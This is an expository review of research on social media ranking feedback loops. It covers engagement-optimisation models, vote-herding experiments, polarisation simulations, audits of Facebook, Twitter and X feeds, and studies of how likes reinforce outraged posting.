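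expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The user can anticipate this. If the expected utility is negative, the user doesn't open the app, so both quantities are zero.

With W = 1, v = 2 and q = 0.8, the first phase lasts five items and is worth 5. The table shows the results as the content becomes harder to put down but is otherwise unchanged.

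| Chance that impulse continues the session (p) | Session length in items | Utility to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | 0 | 0 (the user stays away) |

A company that tracked only session length would see it improve steadily from 5 items to 10, and then the user would quit altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey", and they prove that the value of p that maximises session length is the one at which the user gains nothing. On a real platform, the departures might be harder to spot because different users would leave at different times, and longer sessions among those who remained could hide the losses in the average.

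The company can't solve the problem by studying its session data more closely. Suppose it tries a change and the average session lengthens from 5 items to 9. Perhaps p rose from 0 to 0.8, in which case utility fell from 5 to 1. Or perhaps the content got better and held people's interest for longer, so that q rose from 0.8 to 8/9 while p stayed at 0, in which case utility rose from 5 to 9. An experiment that measured only average session length would show the same improvement in both cases. In this model, a user's decision to come back means that the expected utility isn't negative, but users come back whether their utility is 1 or 9.

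Things that are hard to stop watching are often good, so a platform should not necessarily make its content as easy to put down as possible. Kleinberg and colleagues consider a case where value and compulsion rise together, which we can try out by setting v = 2 + p and keeping the other numbers the same. Utility then rises from 5 at p = 0 to about 6.5 at p = 0.55, where sessions average 6.2 items. It then falls, reaching zero at about p = 0.9, where sessions average 14.5 items. Optimising for session length would therefore help users at first and then harm them, and the session data would not show the turning point.

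The model gives a precise reason to doubt that engagement tracks considered value, but it doesn't include loop delay. Each item is an independent draw from the same distribution, and the platform doesn't update its content in response to the user during a session. Like the formal model of rushed choices by Agan and colleagues, it concerns what a platform can learn from impulsive behaviour, not how soon the platform acts on it. If a company used the model's session lengths to steer its content, it would presumably reach p = 5/6 sooner with a faster loop, but a slower loop would lead to the same value.

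### Early votes that attract more votes

In the calculation with posts A and B, each person reacts independently of everyone else. On most platforms, people can see how others have reacted, so an early reaction may lead to later ones.

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested this in *Social influence bias* (2013) on a news site whose users vote comments up or down. Their experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, and they changed ratings at random, so the comments they favoured were no better than the rest. MIT News reports that an artificial positive rating made the next viewer 32 per cent more likely to vote the comment up and raised its average final rating by 25 per cent. Negative ratings attracted some further negative votes, but more people voted to correct them. The herding appeared in comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those on economics, IT, "fun"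 or general news.

The site in this experiment listed comments by how recent they were, so a vote couldn't move a comment up the page. The 25 per cent effect came from people following one another, not from a ranker, though people often cite the experiment as evidence about algorithms.

Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar experiment on Reddit, where votes do affect the order. Between September 2013 and January 2014, their software randomly gave each of about 93,000 posts and 96,000 comments an up-vote, a down-vote or no vote, and checked the scores four days later. One up-vote raised a post's final score by 11 per cent on average and made it 24.6 per cent more likely to reach a score of 2,000. One down-vote lowered a post's score by 5 per cent and a comment's by 37 per cent. An up-vote on a comment had no reliable effect on its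 average score.

An early vote produced an 11 per cent gain on the site that ranks by votes and a 25 per cent gain on the site that doesn't. The two sites differ too much for a fair comparison, but the results give no sign that ranking multiplied the effect of an early vote. The averages also need some care, because most Reddit posts end with a score of 2 or less and a few reach the thousands, so a few very successful posts strongly influence the mean.

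In the Reddit experiment, the software cast each vote after a random delay of zero to 60 minutes. For posts, a vote cast an hour after publication had nearly the same effect as one cast at once, although Glenski and Weninger had expected immediate votes to matter most. Timing did matter for comments, where an up-vote cast after an hour had no statistically clear effect.

This result counts against the idea that a post's first few minutes determine its success, at least on Reddit in 2013. If the first ten minutes were decisive, a vote cast after 30 minutes should have had much less effect than an immediate one. The experiment didn't test loop delay, though, because the experimenters varied when the vote arrived, not how soon Reddit used it.

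Compounding helps whichever post gets ahead first, whether or not it is a quick reaction. Glenski and Weninger describe an earlier experiment by Lerman and Hogg in which ranking posts by their votes so far made the outcomes inconsistent, because small chance differences early on changed the final scores. Compounding therefore favours hot takes to the extent that they collect reactions sooner.

### Simulations in which people change

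Votes accumulate within hours, but over months people's tastes may also shift towards what they see, and people who post may adjust to whoever responds. Researchers simulate these slower changes because they are hard to test experimentally on a live platform.

*User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2024) represents each user's tastes and each creator's style as an arrow. The recommender tends to show users creators whose arrows point in a similar direction to their own. After each recommendation, the user's arrow turns a little towards a creator the user likes, or away from one the user dislikes. The creator's arrow turns towards the users who liked the work. In simulations with 100 users and 50 creators, larger turns by either users or creators split the population more sharply into opposing camps. *Is Polarization an Inevitable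 Outcome of Similarity-Based Content Recommendations?* (2024) reports that, in a different simulation, users who adapted faster gathered into tighter clusters.

In these results, "faster" means that people change more after each recommendation. The recommender in Lin and colleagues' model always works from everyone's current position. Its loop delay is therefore zero in every run, including the runs with little polarisation, so the results don't prove that fast loops polarise.

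Their results do show how much the selection rule can matter at a constant speed. They measured polarisation on a scale where 1 means that all creators point in the same direction or exactly opposite ones. When the recommender could show any of the 50 creators to any user, polarisation reached 1.00. When it chose only from the five most relevant creators for each user, the figure was 0.35. In the model, the wider choice increases polarisation because it gives all the creators overlapping audiences, which pull them in the same directions. Many people would expect more varied recommendations to reduce polarisation.

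A simpler example shows the effect of delay more clearly. In *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) give each user an opinion between 0 and 1. The recommender shows content at 1 to everyone above 0.5 and content at 0 to everyone else. Each recommendation moves the user's opinion a fixed fraction of the way towards the content. If that fraction is a tenth, ten recommendations move one user from 0.55 to 0.84 and another from 0.45 to 0.16, widening the gap between them from 0.1 to about 0.7.

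Suppose the recommender measured everyone's opinion only once, on the first day. The result would be identical, because nobody's opinion crosses 0.5 and so nobody's recommendations would change. In this model, polarisation requires personalised content and people who move towards it, but not a feedback loop, fast or slow.

Real opinions probably don't drift all the way to the extremes. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2019) adds a pull back towards the user's original view. Opinions run from −1 to 1, each news article takes one side or the other, and people click more often on articles they agree with. The recommender usually shows the side with the higher click rate so far, and occasionally shows the other.

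Their formulas give the point where a user's opinion settles. Suppose a user starts at 0.2, and the original view and each new article have equal pull. If every article takes the positive side, the opinion settles at 0.6 and the user clicks on 80 per cent of articles. If a tenth of the articles take the other side, the opinion settles at about 0.5 and the user clicks on 70 per cent. With an even mix, the figures are 0.1 and 50 per cent. The platform loses clicks as it reduces its effect on the user, and Rossi and colleagues report the same trade-off from their own simulations.

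These opinion models assume that people engage with what they agree with, though De Pasquale and colleagues acknowledge that people also engage with content they find offensive or enraging. The models therefore can't represent the angry reply to the post about banning bicycles, which is the sort of quick reaction that critics of fast feeds have in mind.

### What a fast loop does well

A short loop delay also lets a platform respond sooner to negative reactions to a post. Suppose a scam post reaches 1,000 people a minute, and many of them report it straight away. If the platform acts on the reports after five minutes, it has shown the post to 5,000 people. If it takes an hour, it has shown it to 60,000. The benefit depends on how fast people recognise the problem. If the post is a plausible rumour that journalists need a day to disprove, the early reactions may all be positive, and the fast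 loop will spread it.

Fast burial can also hit the wrong posts. Software chose the Reddit comments that lost 37 per cent of their score to one early down-vote at random, so the down-votes did not reflect the comments' quality. Glenski and Weninger suspect that the loss was partly due to Reddit displaying only the top 200 comments by default. In a long thread, a single down-vote may be enough to hide a comment, leaving readers unable to vote it back up.

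The stronger argument for speed is still that interests shift, and a recommendation that is merely out of date does not reflect users' considered preferences. De Pasquale and colleagues give the example of a news platform that gets more sports readers at weekends and more political readers before an election.

They also describe how a fast loop can serve a slow goal. Harms such as polarisation, or creators giving up, develop over weeks or months, while the ranker has to choose posts within seconds or minutes. The platform can set a long-term target for some kind of post and let the ranker track it. Whenever that kind of post falls behind schedule, its score goes up by

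gain × (showings due by now − showings so far)

and when it is on schedule, the boost is zero. Say a platform wants to show 700 local news stories in a week, or 100 a day. After three days it has shown 240, so it is 60 behind. With a gain of 0.001, every local story gets an extra 0.06 at that point, and the boost shrinks as the gap closes, to 0.03 when the platform is 30 behind. The ranker can catch up on a day when many readers want local news anyway, which costs less than forcing in a fixed quota every hour. With a long delay, the ranker would overshoot, because it would keep adding the boost after the stories had caught up. Here speed helps the platform pursue something other than immediate reactions, though somebody has to choose the target first.

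Researchers don't agree on whether feedback loops narrow what people see, and two simulations by largely the same group reached different results. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) used Amazon purchase histories and concluded that the loop made each person's purchases more varied but concentrated overall demand on a few popular products. A few months later, *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (2026) added music listening data from Last.fm, followed the simulated users over 24 months, and found that each person's consumption became less varied over time.

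The two findings come from different comparisons. At the end of the simulation, people who followed recommendations more often had more varied consumption than people who followed them less, but variety fell over time within every group. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the apparent gain in the first comparison was an illusion, which may be too strong. They report the decline at every rate of following recommendations they tested, including zero. If people who ignore the recommender also narrow their choices, the recommender can't be the whole cause, and some of the decline may come from how the simulation models people's own habits.

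Concentration on popular items also grew more slowly as the simulation went on, which fits the view that loops level off. These results don't show whether the speed of the loop matters, because the simulated recommender retrained once a month throughout. Running the same simulation with daily and yearly retraining would be an easy way to test this.

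## Auditing a live feed

An audit measures what people see in their feeds, which published code and simulations can't show. It is usually done from outside the company. The auditor chooses a baseline, collects the ranked feed and the baseline for the same person at the same moment, asks that person about the posts, and calculates which kinds of post the ranker amplifies.

### What to compare the feed with

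Suppose hot takes make up 5 per cent of all posts on a platform, 20 per cent of recent posts from the accounts one user follows, and 30 per cent of that user's ranked feed. The ranker amplifies hot takes 6 times relative to the whole platform, but only 1.5 times relative to the followed accounts. The two figures differ because the user chose to follow people who post hot takes. Most audits use a chronological feed as the baseline so that they don't attribute the effect of that choice to the ranker.

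Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, point out that the ranker may still be giving users what they want. A user may follow a columnist mainly for the furious posts, with no way to follow only those. To rule this out, the auditor has to ask users which individual posts they want. If hot takes make up only 10 per cent of the posts the user says they want, the ranked feed contains three times as many as the user would choose.

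A chronological feed is a biased baseline for an audit because it gives the most space to whoever posts most often. Over months, people also follow accounts that the ranker has shown them, so the baseline comes to include some of the ranker's influence, which the audit won't measure.

The auditor needs to capture the ranked and chronological feeds at the same moment because the news changes. Posts in a ranked feed from the evening of an election would look angrier than those in a chronological feed from that morning, whatever the ranker did.

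With only ten posts in each feed, many users will have no hot takes in the baseline, so calculating a ratio for them would mean dividing by zero. Auditors often report the difference in averages instead, in units of standard deviation (SD), which measures how much the baseline posts vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 SD is a small difference, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. To check whether the difference could be due to chance, auditors can randomly decide for each user whether to swap the labels "ranked" and "chronological", then recalculate the difference. They repeat this thousands of times and count how often the shuffled data produces a difference at least as large as the real one.

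### Ways to get the data

| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Browser extension | What real users see, along with their opinions of it | What people see in phone apps, or what people who refuse to install it see |
| Test accounts | How one change in behaviour alters the feed | Whether a person would value the posts |
| Donated data | Years of a real person's activity, including on a phone | Often, the posts that the person scrolled past |
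| Access under Article 40 of the EU Digital Services Act | Internal records that outsiders can't collect | Anything outside the approved request |

Test accounts, also called sock puppets, are programs that pose as users. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, review several audits that used them, including one that ran 120 accounts on X during the 2024 US presidential election. They also report the common criticism that a ranker learns from behaviour, and a test account has only the behaviour its programmer gave it. Some researchers therefore run accounts in pairs, with one imitating a real user and the other following recommendations at random. An auditor interested in quick reactions could run two accounts with the same history, have one reply at once to every angry post and the other never reply, and measure how much their feeds come to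 differ.

Donated data usually comes from the personal records that people can request from a platform, a right that European privacy law guarantees. These files are a good record of what someone did but are less useful for calculating amplification, which also requires the posts that the person saw and ignored.

Article 40 applies to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and it gives researchers two routes to data. The first covers public data, such as posts and their like counts. The second lets researchers request internal data through a national regulator if they are studying a systemic risk in the EU, such as harm to elections or public health. They must also be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets, and details of a ranker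 might well qualify. The second route only opened in October 2025, after researchers had collected the data for all the audits below.

### Rankers trained on rushed choices

*Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023), the study behind the Facebook example in *The Inversion Problem*, comes closest to testing the case against quick reactions. It combined laboratory experiments with audits of Facebook in the US and India to examine favouritism towards people of one's own group, which psychologists expect to be stronger in snap decisions.

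In the first experiment, 981 Americans each chose four films from a list of 42 that came with reviews. Software gave each reviewer a random name that suggested a race and a gender, so the films reviewed under familiar-sounding names were no better than the rest. Some participants had five minutes, were warned that this was not much time, and saw a clock that counted down in milliseconds. The others had 15 minutes, were told that this was plenty, and saw a clock without the milliseconds.

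Participants chose about 18 per cent of the films recommended by someone outside their group. When the reviewer's name matched their race or gender, rushed participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose the film. For unrushed participants, the difference was 1.4 points in the paper's text and 0.9 in its regression table. The time pressure was fairly mild, as the rushed group took 3.8 minutes on average and the unrushed group 5.7.

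Agan and her co-authors then trained one ranker on the rushed choices and another on the unrushed choices. Both used the same method and the same ten inputs, such as the film's rating, the participant's favourite genre, and the race and gender of the reviewer and the participant. Both then ranked films for the same people, whose choices were in neither ranker's training data. The ranker trained on rushed choices put own-group films 2.7 places higher than other films, while the one trained on unrushed choices put them about one place higher. Only the training data differed, so this is good evidence that training on rushed choices can make a ranker more biased.

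The second experiment is harder to interpret. Among 753 white men, the preference for own-group films was 0.5 points when they were rushed and 0.8 when they were not, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero. Yet the ranker trained on the rushed choices showed more favouritism than the one trained on unrushed choices, at 3.3 places compared with 1.9.

Agan and colleagues explain how a ranker can show a bias that is hard to see in people's choices. The ranker averages over many similar films, which removes noise, and then turns small differences into an order. If 21 films each have a 19 per cent chance of being chosen and 21 others each have an 18 per cent chance, every film in the first set will rank above every film in the second, so a gap of one percentage point becomes an average gap of 21 places.

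Ranking magnifies chance differences in the same way, though. In the second experiment the raw choices went slightly against the theory, with a wide margin of error, so a ranker trained on another 753 men could have come out differently. The paper's error estimates seem to measure how consistently one trained ranker favours own-group films, not how much the result would vary with new participants, so the first experiment provides most of the evidence.

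Agan (2025) registered a larger follow-up under the same title, which may settle the matter. The plan calls for 3,200 white men. It includes two versions of the rushed condition, one with five minutes and one with one minute, because the researchers don't know how fast people must go before they choose automatically. The registry entry, last updated in July 2025, gives no results.

A third experiment from the 2023 paper ran the feedback loop for one cycle. All 757 participants were white men choosing in a rush. Half saw the films in random order, and half saw them in the order chosen by the ranker trained on the second experiment's rushed choices. That ranker moved own-group films up by about eight places, roughly as much as it moved films in a participant's favourite genre. The preference for own-group films was 0.9 points with the random order and 3.6 points with the ranked one. The second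 group was told that an algorithm had ranked the films by what they would like most, so some of the increase may come from people trusting the ranking.

### News Feed and friend suggestions

The comparison of News Feed with "People You May Know" depends on people choosing friends more carefully than they react to posts. In a survey, 300 users reported that they did, by 0.22 SD on a combined measure.

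Between March and October 2020, researchers watched over Zoom as 662 US users scrolled through the first 60 posts in their News Feeds. For each post that came from a person, the user rated it on a scale from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to see"), and the researcher noted the poster's apparent race. In 436 sessions, they did the same for 60 friend suggestions. The team repeated the audit with about 200 people in India, comparing Hindus and Muslims instead of racial groups.

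The table shows how many places higher Facebook ranked people from the user's own group, after adjusting for the user's ratings. The ranges are 95 per cent margins of error, calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| | News Feed | People You May Know |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.19 ± 0.41 | −0.24 ± 0.43 |
| India | 1.11 ± 0.78 | 0.15 ± 0.68 |

For comparison, posts that US users wanted 1 SD more ranked 1.69 places higher, so the difference in rank for posts by people of the user's own race was about 70 per cent as large. Users rated both groups' posts about equally, and they probably weren't hiding a preference. The researchers didn't tell them that the study was about race, and none of the 50 users they asked to guess its purpose mentioned race.

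The evidence that News Feed is biased is stronger than the evidence that friend suggestions are not. The US sample was young, two-thirds female and about 40 per cent Asian. Reweighting it to match the US population left the News Feed figure at 1.19 places but changed the figure for friend suggestions to 0.35, with a margin of error wide enough to include 1.19. In India, the difference between the two tools' results is small enough that it could be due to chance.

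Agan and colleagues also acknowledge that the two tools differ in more than how carefully people choose. Users rated posts by how much they wanted to see them but rated friend suggestions by how familiar the person was, and someone can recognise a former colleague instantly without wanting to be friends.

The paper reports one more result that could reflect the loop, but the evidence is weak. Own-group posts made up 44.7 per cent of the posts that users most wanted, 50.5 per cent of the first ten that Facebook showed, and 59.9 per cent of those that users had recently liked or commented on. But own-group posts also made up 60 per cent of all the posts by people in the News Feed audit, so the lower figures may come from a different way of counting, perhaps one that includes posts by companies.

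This work supports the idea that quick choices can mislead a ranker, but its evidence concerns race and religion, not hot takes. Only the participants' speed in choosing varied. Each laboratory ranker trained once on a complete set of choices, so loop delay played no part.

### Anger on Twitter in 2023

Milli and her co-authors studied something closer to hot takes. In February 2023, 806 US Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets from their ranked timeline and covered the screen so they couldn't read them yet. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order, without knowing which timeline each came from. They said what emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets,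 they also answered questions about the tweets' slant and their own opinion of each political side.

| Ranked timeline compared with chronological | Difference in SD |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Strength of political slant | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
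| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Readers' opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

The increase in anger was the largest effect, and it can't come only from whom people follow, since the baseline accounts for that. Only one of the predictions the researchers registered in advance failed. They had expected the ranked timeline to make readers happier and less angry, reasoning that a company would want people to leave in a good mood. Instead, readers felt more of every emotion the survey asked about.

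The last two rows of the table are the most relevant to considered judgement. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked timeline than with the chronological one. But when asked about individual tweets, people only slightly preferred the ranked selection overall. For political tweets, where ranking also increased anger the most, they preferred the chronological selection.

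These answers may not count as considered judgements. Participants rated about 20 tweets in a row for a survey, and some were probably in a hurry to finish. Attention checks removed people who weren't reading, but participants didn't rate the tweets again a day later. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally.

The researchers then built a third timeline for each participant. They scored each of the roughly 20 tweets 1 if the person wanted to see such tweets, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten with the highest scores, breaking ties at random. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this timeline contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, weaker political slant and less hostility. Some of that improvement was inevitable, because the same people judged, at nearly the same time, whether a tweet annoyed them and whether they wanted more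 like it. GPT-4 rated the tweets separately, and its ratings showed the same general pattern in the main comparison, which suggests that readers weren't imagining the anger in the tweets.

As a side effect, ranking by stated preferences favoured the reader's own political side more than the original ranking did. The new timeline was less partisan almost entirely because it showed fewer tweets from the other side. It was less hostile because it cut attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Agan and her co-authors had found the opposite on Facebook, where the ranking favoured people's own group more than their stated preferences did. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty may be partly deliberate, in which case giving people time to think wouldn't remove it.

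When several tweets had the same score, the researchers tried choosing the less hostile one instead of choosing at random, a small change that seemed to help. Hostile content fell sharply, and the timeline no longer showed people more from their own side. Both versions had only 20 tweets to choose from, half of them picked by Twitter's ranker, so the results don't show what a platform could do with thousands. A larger pool might include plenty of polite posts from the other side that people would be glad to see.

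### Which accounts gained

Efstratiou and colleagues reanalysed the same data to see which accounts the ranker favoured. Most participants leaned left, so the researchers matched each of the 188 right-leaning participants with a similar left-leaning one. Among these 376 people, the ranked timeline concentrated attention on fewer accounts. Elon Musk, who had recently bought Twitter, appeared in 94 people's chronological timelines and 179 people's ranked ones. The other accounts that gained the most were mostly political provocateurs and viral-content accounts, while the satirical site The Onion, the Associated Press and the *New York Times* lost the most.

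Overall, right-leaning accounts gained reach and left-leaning accounts lost it. To find out why, the researchers had an AI model label tweets as "agitating" if they stirred up controversy or conflict, which is close to a definition of a hot take. The model gave this label to 30 per cent of the average right-leaning account's tweets, compared with 22 per cent for left-leaning accounts and 12 per cent for neutral ones.

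Across 2,667 accounts, those with a larger share of agitating tweets gained more reach from the ranker. Accounts that Musk had replied to or retweeted gained the most, reaching an average of 1.5 more of the 376 participants. Once the analysis controlled for these and other factors, right-leaning accounts had no further advantage. Left-leaning accounts still gained less reach than neutral ones, so behaviour explains only part of the political difference.

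These are correlations, and Musk may have replied to accounts that were already rising. The AI labels also agreed only moderately well with one researcher's own labels for 200 tweets. A bigger problem may be that the analysis leaves out how often accounts post. News agencies tweet all day and so fill a chronological timeline. Some of their apparent loss could mean only that the ranked timeline doesn't reward volume, which many users would welcome. The link with agitating tweets is harder to explain this way, unless agitators tend to post less often.

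This reanalysis is better evidence than most for the third link in the argument, that exposure shifts towards provocative posts. It doesn't show that quick reactions caused the shift, because the data contain no reaction times.

### Values and replies on X in 2024

The finding mentioned earlier, that X amplifies posts at odds with users' values, comes from an audit that Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues describe in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (2026). In September and October 2024, they used a browser extension to record the "For You" feeds of 715 US users, along with posts from the accounts those users followed. An AI model labelled each post for 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and concern for nature. The researchers then calculated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the "For You"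 feed.

Participants had said how important each value was to them. The researchers compared each person's ranking of the values with three other rankings, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings match, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Compared with the person's stated values | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Values in posts from followed accounts | 0.30 |
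| Values the ranker amplified, all users | −0.15 |
| Values the ranker amplified, Democrats | −0.23 |
| Values the ranker amplified, Republicans | −0.04 |

People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, so the mismatch came from what the ranker selected. The mismatch was weak overall and close to zero for Republicans. In a second study by the same team, the correlation was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. The difference between the parties therefore looks more reliable than the claim that X's ranker works against everyone's values.

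The ranker boosted posts about security, tradition and following rules, and demoted posts about caring for others and being dependable. The study seems to use one set of amplification figures for all users, so the party gap could exist even if X learned nothing different about each party. If X boosted posts about tradition for everyone, the result would suit people who value tradition, and more of them are Republicans.

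Epstein and colleagues prefer an explanation based on replies. People mostly liked and reposted content that matched their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlations were −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. X's code from 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Democrats may therefore argue with posts they dislike, which causes the ranker to show them more such posts and leads to more arguments.

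This is the loop that critics of quick reactions describe, but the evidence for it here is thin. The study recorded only 961 likes, reposts and replies, from 149 people. Replies made up 6.8 per cent of these, or roughly 65, split between two parties. The study also didn't record how quickly people wrote them, so a careful rebuttal that took 20 minutes counts the same as a quick insult. The study is observational, and according to the paper, a larger experiment has to test whether replies cause the mismatch.

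The data also predate X's 2026 ranking system, which gives replies a smaller standard weight. The study covers only posts from followed accounts, so it would miss a post about banning bicycles from an account the user doesn't follow.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports a milder result. When participants set up feeds according to their own values, the order of posts had no correlation with the engagement-based order. That would make engagement-based ranking unrelated to people's values rather than opposed to them. Epstein's team has built a similar tool, a browser extension that reorders X by the values a user selects. Epstein told Stanford University (2026) that the extension could produce feeds that merely echo personal tastes, which resembles the side effect Milli and her co-authors found.

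### When young adults build the feed

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) gave people aged 18 to 24 one minute to scroll through eight Facebook posts and respond instinctively. Participants then chose more carefully, dividing ten coins among eight other posts of the same types according to how much they wanted each type in an ideal feed. They engaged about equally with reliable and unreliable sources, but gave significantly more coins to reliable ones.

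The test seems well suited to comparing quick reactions with considered judgements, but it changes several things at once. Participants had more time, and they also had a limited number of coins, whereas likes were unlimited. Someone might like both a science post and a conspiracy theory, but give the coins to the science post when forced to choose.

The researchers interviewed 20 people, all of whom had engaged with low-quality news that they gave one coin or none. They deliberately excluded four people who had not done this, so the interviews can't be used to estimate how common the behavior is, but they are more useful for learning how people explain it. One participant described liking a single conspiracy post and then getting many similar ones.

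In the interviews, participants arranged a feed from 15 posts for a fictional person, such as a liberal activist or a young conservative. The researchers compared each result with the same posts ranked by the likes and other engagement they had received on Facebook. The participants' feeds resembled this ranking less than randomly ordered feeds did, so participants tended to put popular posts lower rather than simply ignore popularity. They also favoured more reliable sources near the top.

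The participants' feeds contained about as wide a mix of political views as the engagement-based one. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that stated preferences needn't create echo chambers, which seems to contradict the Twitter result. But they had chosen the 15 posts to cover a range of views, and participants were choosing for somebody else. People may want balanced news for a fictional 18-year-old and still skip the other side's posts in their own feeds.

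### The missing test of loop delay

None of these audits varied loop delay. Each recorded a ranker with whatever delay it had at the time. The participant who liked one conspiracy post and then got many more had clearly encountered a feedback loop, but those posts might have been just as unwelcome if they had arrived a day later.

An outsider could measure part of the delay with test accounts. One account replies to several posts about bicycles, a matching account doesn't, and both refresh every minute until their feeds differ. On X, the three-minute cache could hide any change at first. The test would measure only how soon a reaction affects the same user's feed. A reply's effect on a stranger's feed through training is almost impossible to trace from outside, because millions of other reactions are changing the model at the same time.

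Measuring the delay still wouldn't show how it affects the feed. A platform that updates every five minutes and one that updates every night will also have different users, posts and weights, so comparing their feeds proves little. Experiments that switch people to another feed can't isolate the delay either, because they replace the whole ranker. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) describes one such experiment with nearly 5,000 X users.

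A platform could easily run the direct test by updating the same ranker every few minutes for some users and once a day for others, then asking both groups about the posts they saw. ByteDance compared update schedules but measured only click predictions. Researchers could use Article 40 to ask a platform for the results of similar tests on its feed. They would first have to persuade a regulator that the timing of a ranker's updates contributes to a systemic risk, and no audit yet exists to support that claim.

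## Measuring how fast feedback changes what people post

Audits compare different ways of ordering posts that already exist. But the person who posted about banning bicycles sees the replies, often within minutes, and may write the next post differently. If enough people do this, the posts themselves change as well as their order, and even a chronological feed fills up with whatever gets a response.

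This second loop changes people's habits instead of a model's parameters. The ranker still affects it by determining how many people see a post and can therefore like it.

### Learning from likes

Psychologists often explain the loop as reinforcement learning, in which an action that turns out better than expected becomes more likely. The simplest version updates an expectation after each post:

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (likes received − likes expected)

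The part in brackets is called the prediction error. The learning rate, between 0 and 1, sets how far one result moves the expectation.

Suppose an author expects 5 likes from an angry post and 5 from a calm one, and has a learning rate of 0.2. A standard formula turns the expectations into a choice:

chance of an angry post = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−0.3 × extra likes expected from anger))

The 0.3 sets how much the author cares about likes. The chance starts at 50 per cent. The table uses invented numbers of likes to show what happens after four angry posts.

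| Angry post | Likes expected | Likes received | New expectation | Chance that the next post is angry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 15 | 7 | 65% |
| Second | 7 | 15 | 8.6 | 75% |
| Third | 8.6 | 15 | 9.9 | 81% |
| Fourth | 9.9 | 8 | 9.5 | 79% |

Eight likes would have pleasantly surprised the author on the first post but are disappointing on the fourth. The chance also depends on when the author checks the likes. If the author had written the first three posts before checking, it would have stayed at 50 per cent for all three.

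In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) used a related model to predict when people post. In their model, posting takes effort, but waiting means missing out on likes, so people should post sooner when likes are plentiful. They tested this on about a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three forums about fashion and gardening. On Instagram, the wait between posts was about 18 per cent (eight hours) shorter when a user's recent rate of likes was high than when it was low. In an experiment, 176 people shared memes for 25 minutes, receiving 0 to 9 likes per post in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. They waited about 11 per cent longer between posts in the half with fewer likes.

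### Outrage on Twitter

*How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known study of what people post, as opposed to when. The researchers collected 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 users. About half had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court. The rest, who were less political, had tweeted about United Airlines staff forcibly removing a passenger. Software trained on 26,000 labelled tweets identified moral outrage, which the researchers defined as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived moral violation, together with blame or a wish to punish someone.

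When a user's outraged tweets got twice the usual number of likes and shares, the user expressed 2 to 3 per cent more outrage the next day they tweeted. If each further doubling had the same effect, 32 times the usual response would predict a rise of only 10 to 16 per cent. The analysis adjusted for how much people tweeted, how much outrage they had expressed in the past week and how much feedback their other tweets received. However, an argument the user was already having could still have produced both the likes and the next day's outrage.

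Brady and colleagues also tested the prediction error directly, by comparing each day's feedback with the average for the previous seven days. Better feedback than usual predicted more outrage in both groups. Worse feedback predicted less outrage in the Kavanaugh group but had no reliable effect in the United group. If people learn more from success than from failure, outrage could build up over time, because it would rise after a popular tweet but not fall after an ignored one.

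The effect was weaker among people with longer histories on Twitter. The paper suggests that these users had already made their larger adjustments. If so, a study of experienced users would understate the total effect.

Two experiments, each with 120 participants, then varied the feedback. Participants first scrolled through 12 tweets from a fictional network, with either most or none of the tweets expressing outrage. They then chose 30 times between a tweet expressing outrage and a neutral one to "post", with an incentive to collect likes. In the first experiment, tweets expressing outrage earned more likes on average for all participants.

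On their first choice, participants who had just read a mostly outraged feed favoured the outraged tweet by about 5 to 1, while the others favoured the neutral tweet by about 1.7 to 1. The others' odds of choosing outrage then rose by about 10 per cent with each round, which would take a person from a 37 per cent chance of choosing the outraged tweet to about 90 per cent by the last round. The effect is far larger than on Twitter, but participants were trying to win likes and didn't have to write anything or attach their names to their choices. The experiment shows that people can quickly learn what a network rewards, but it doesn't show that they would choose to post it.

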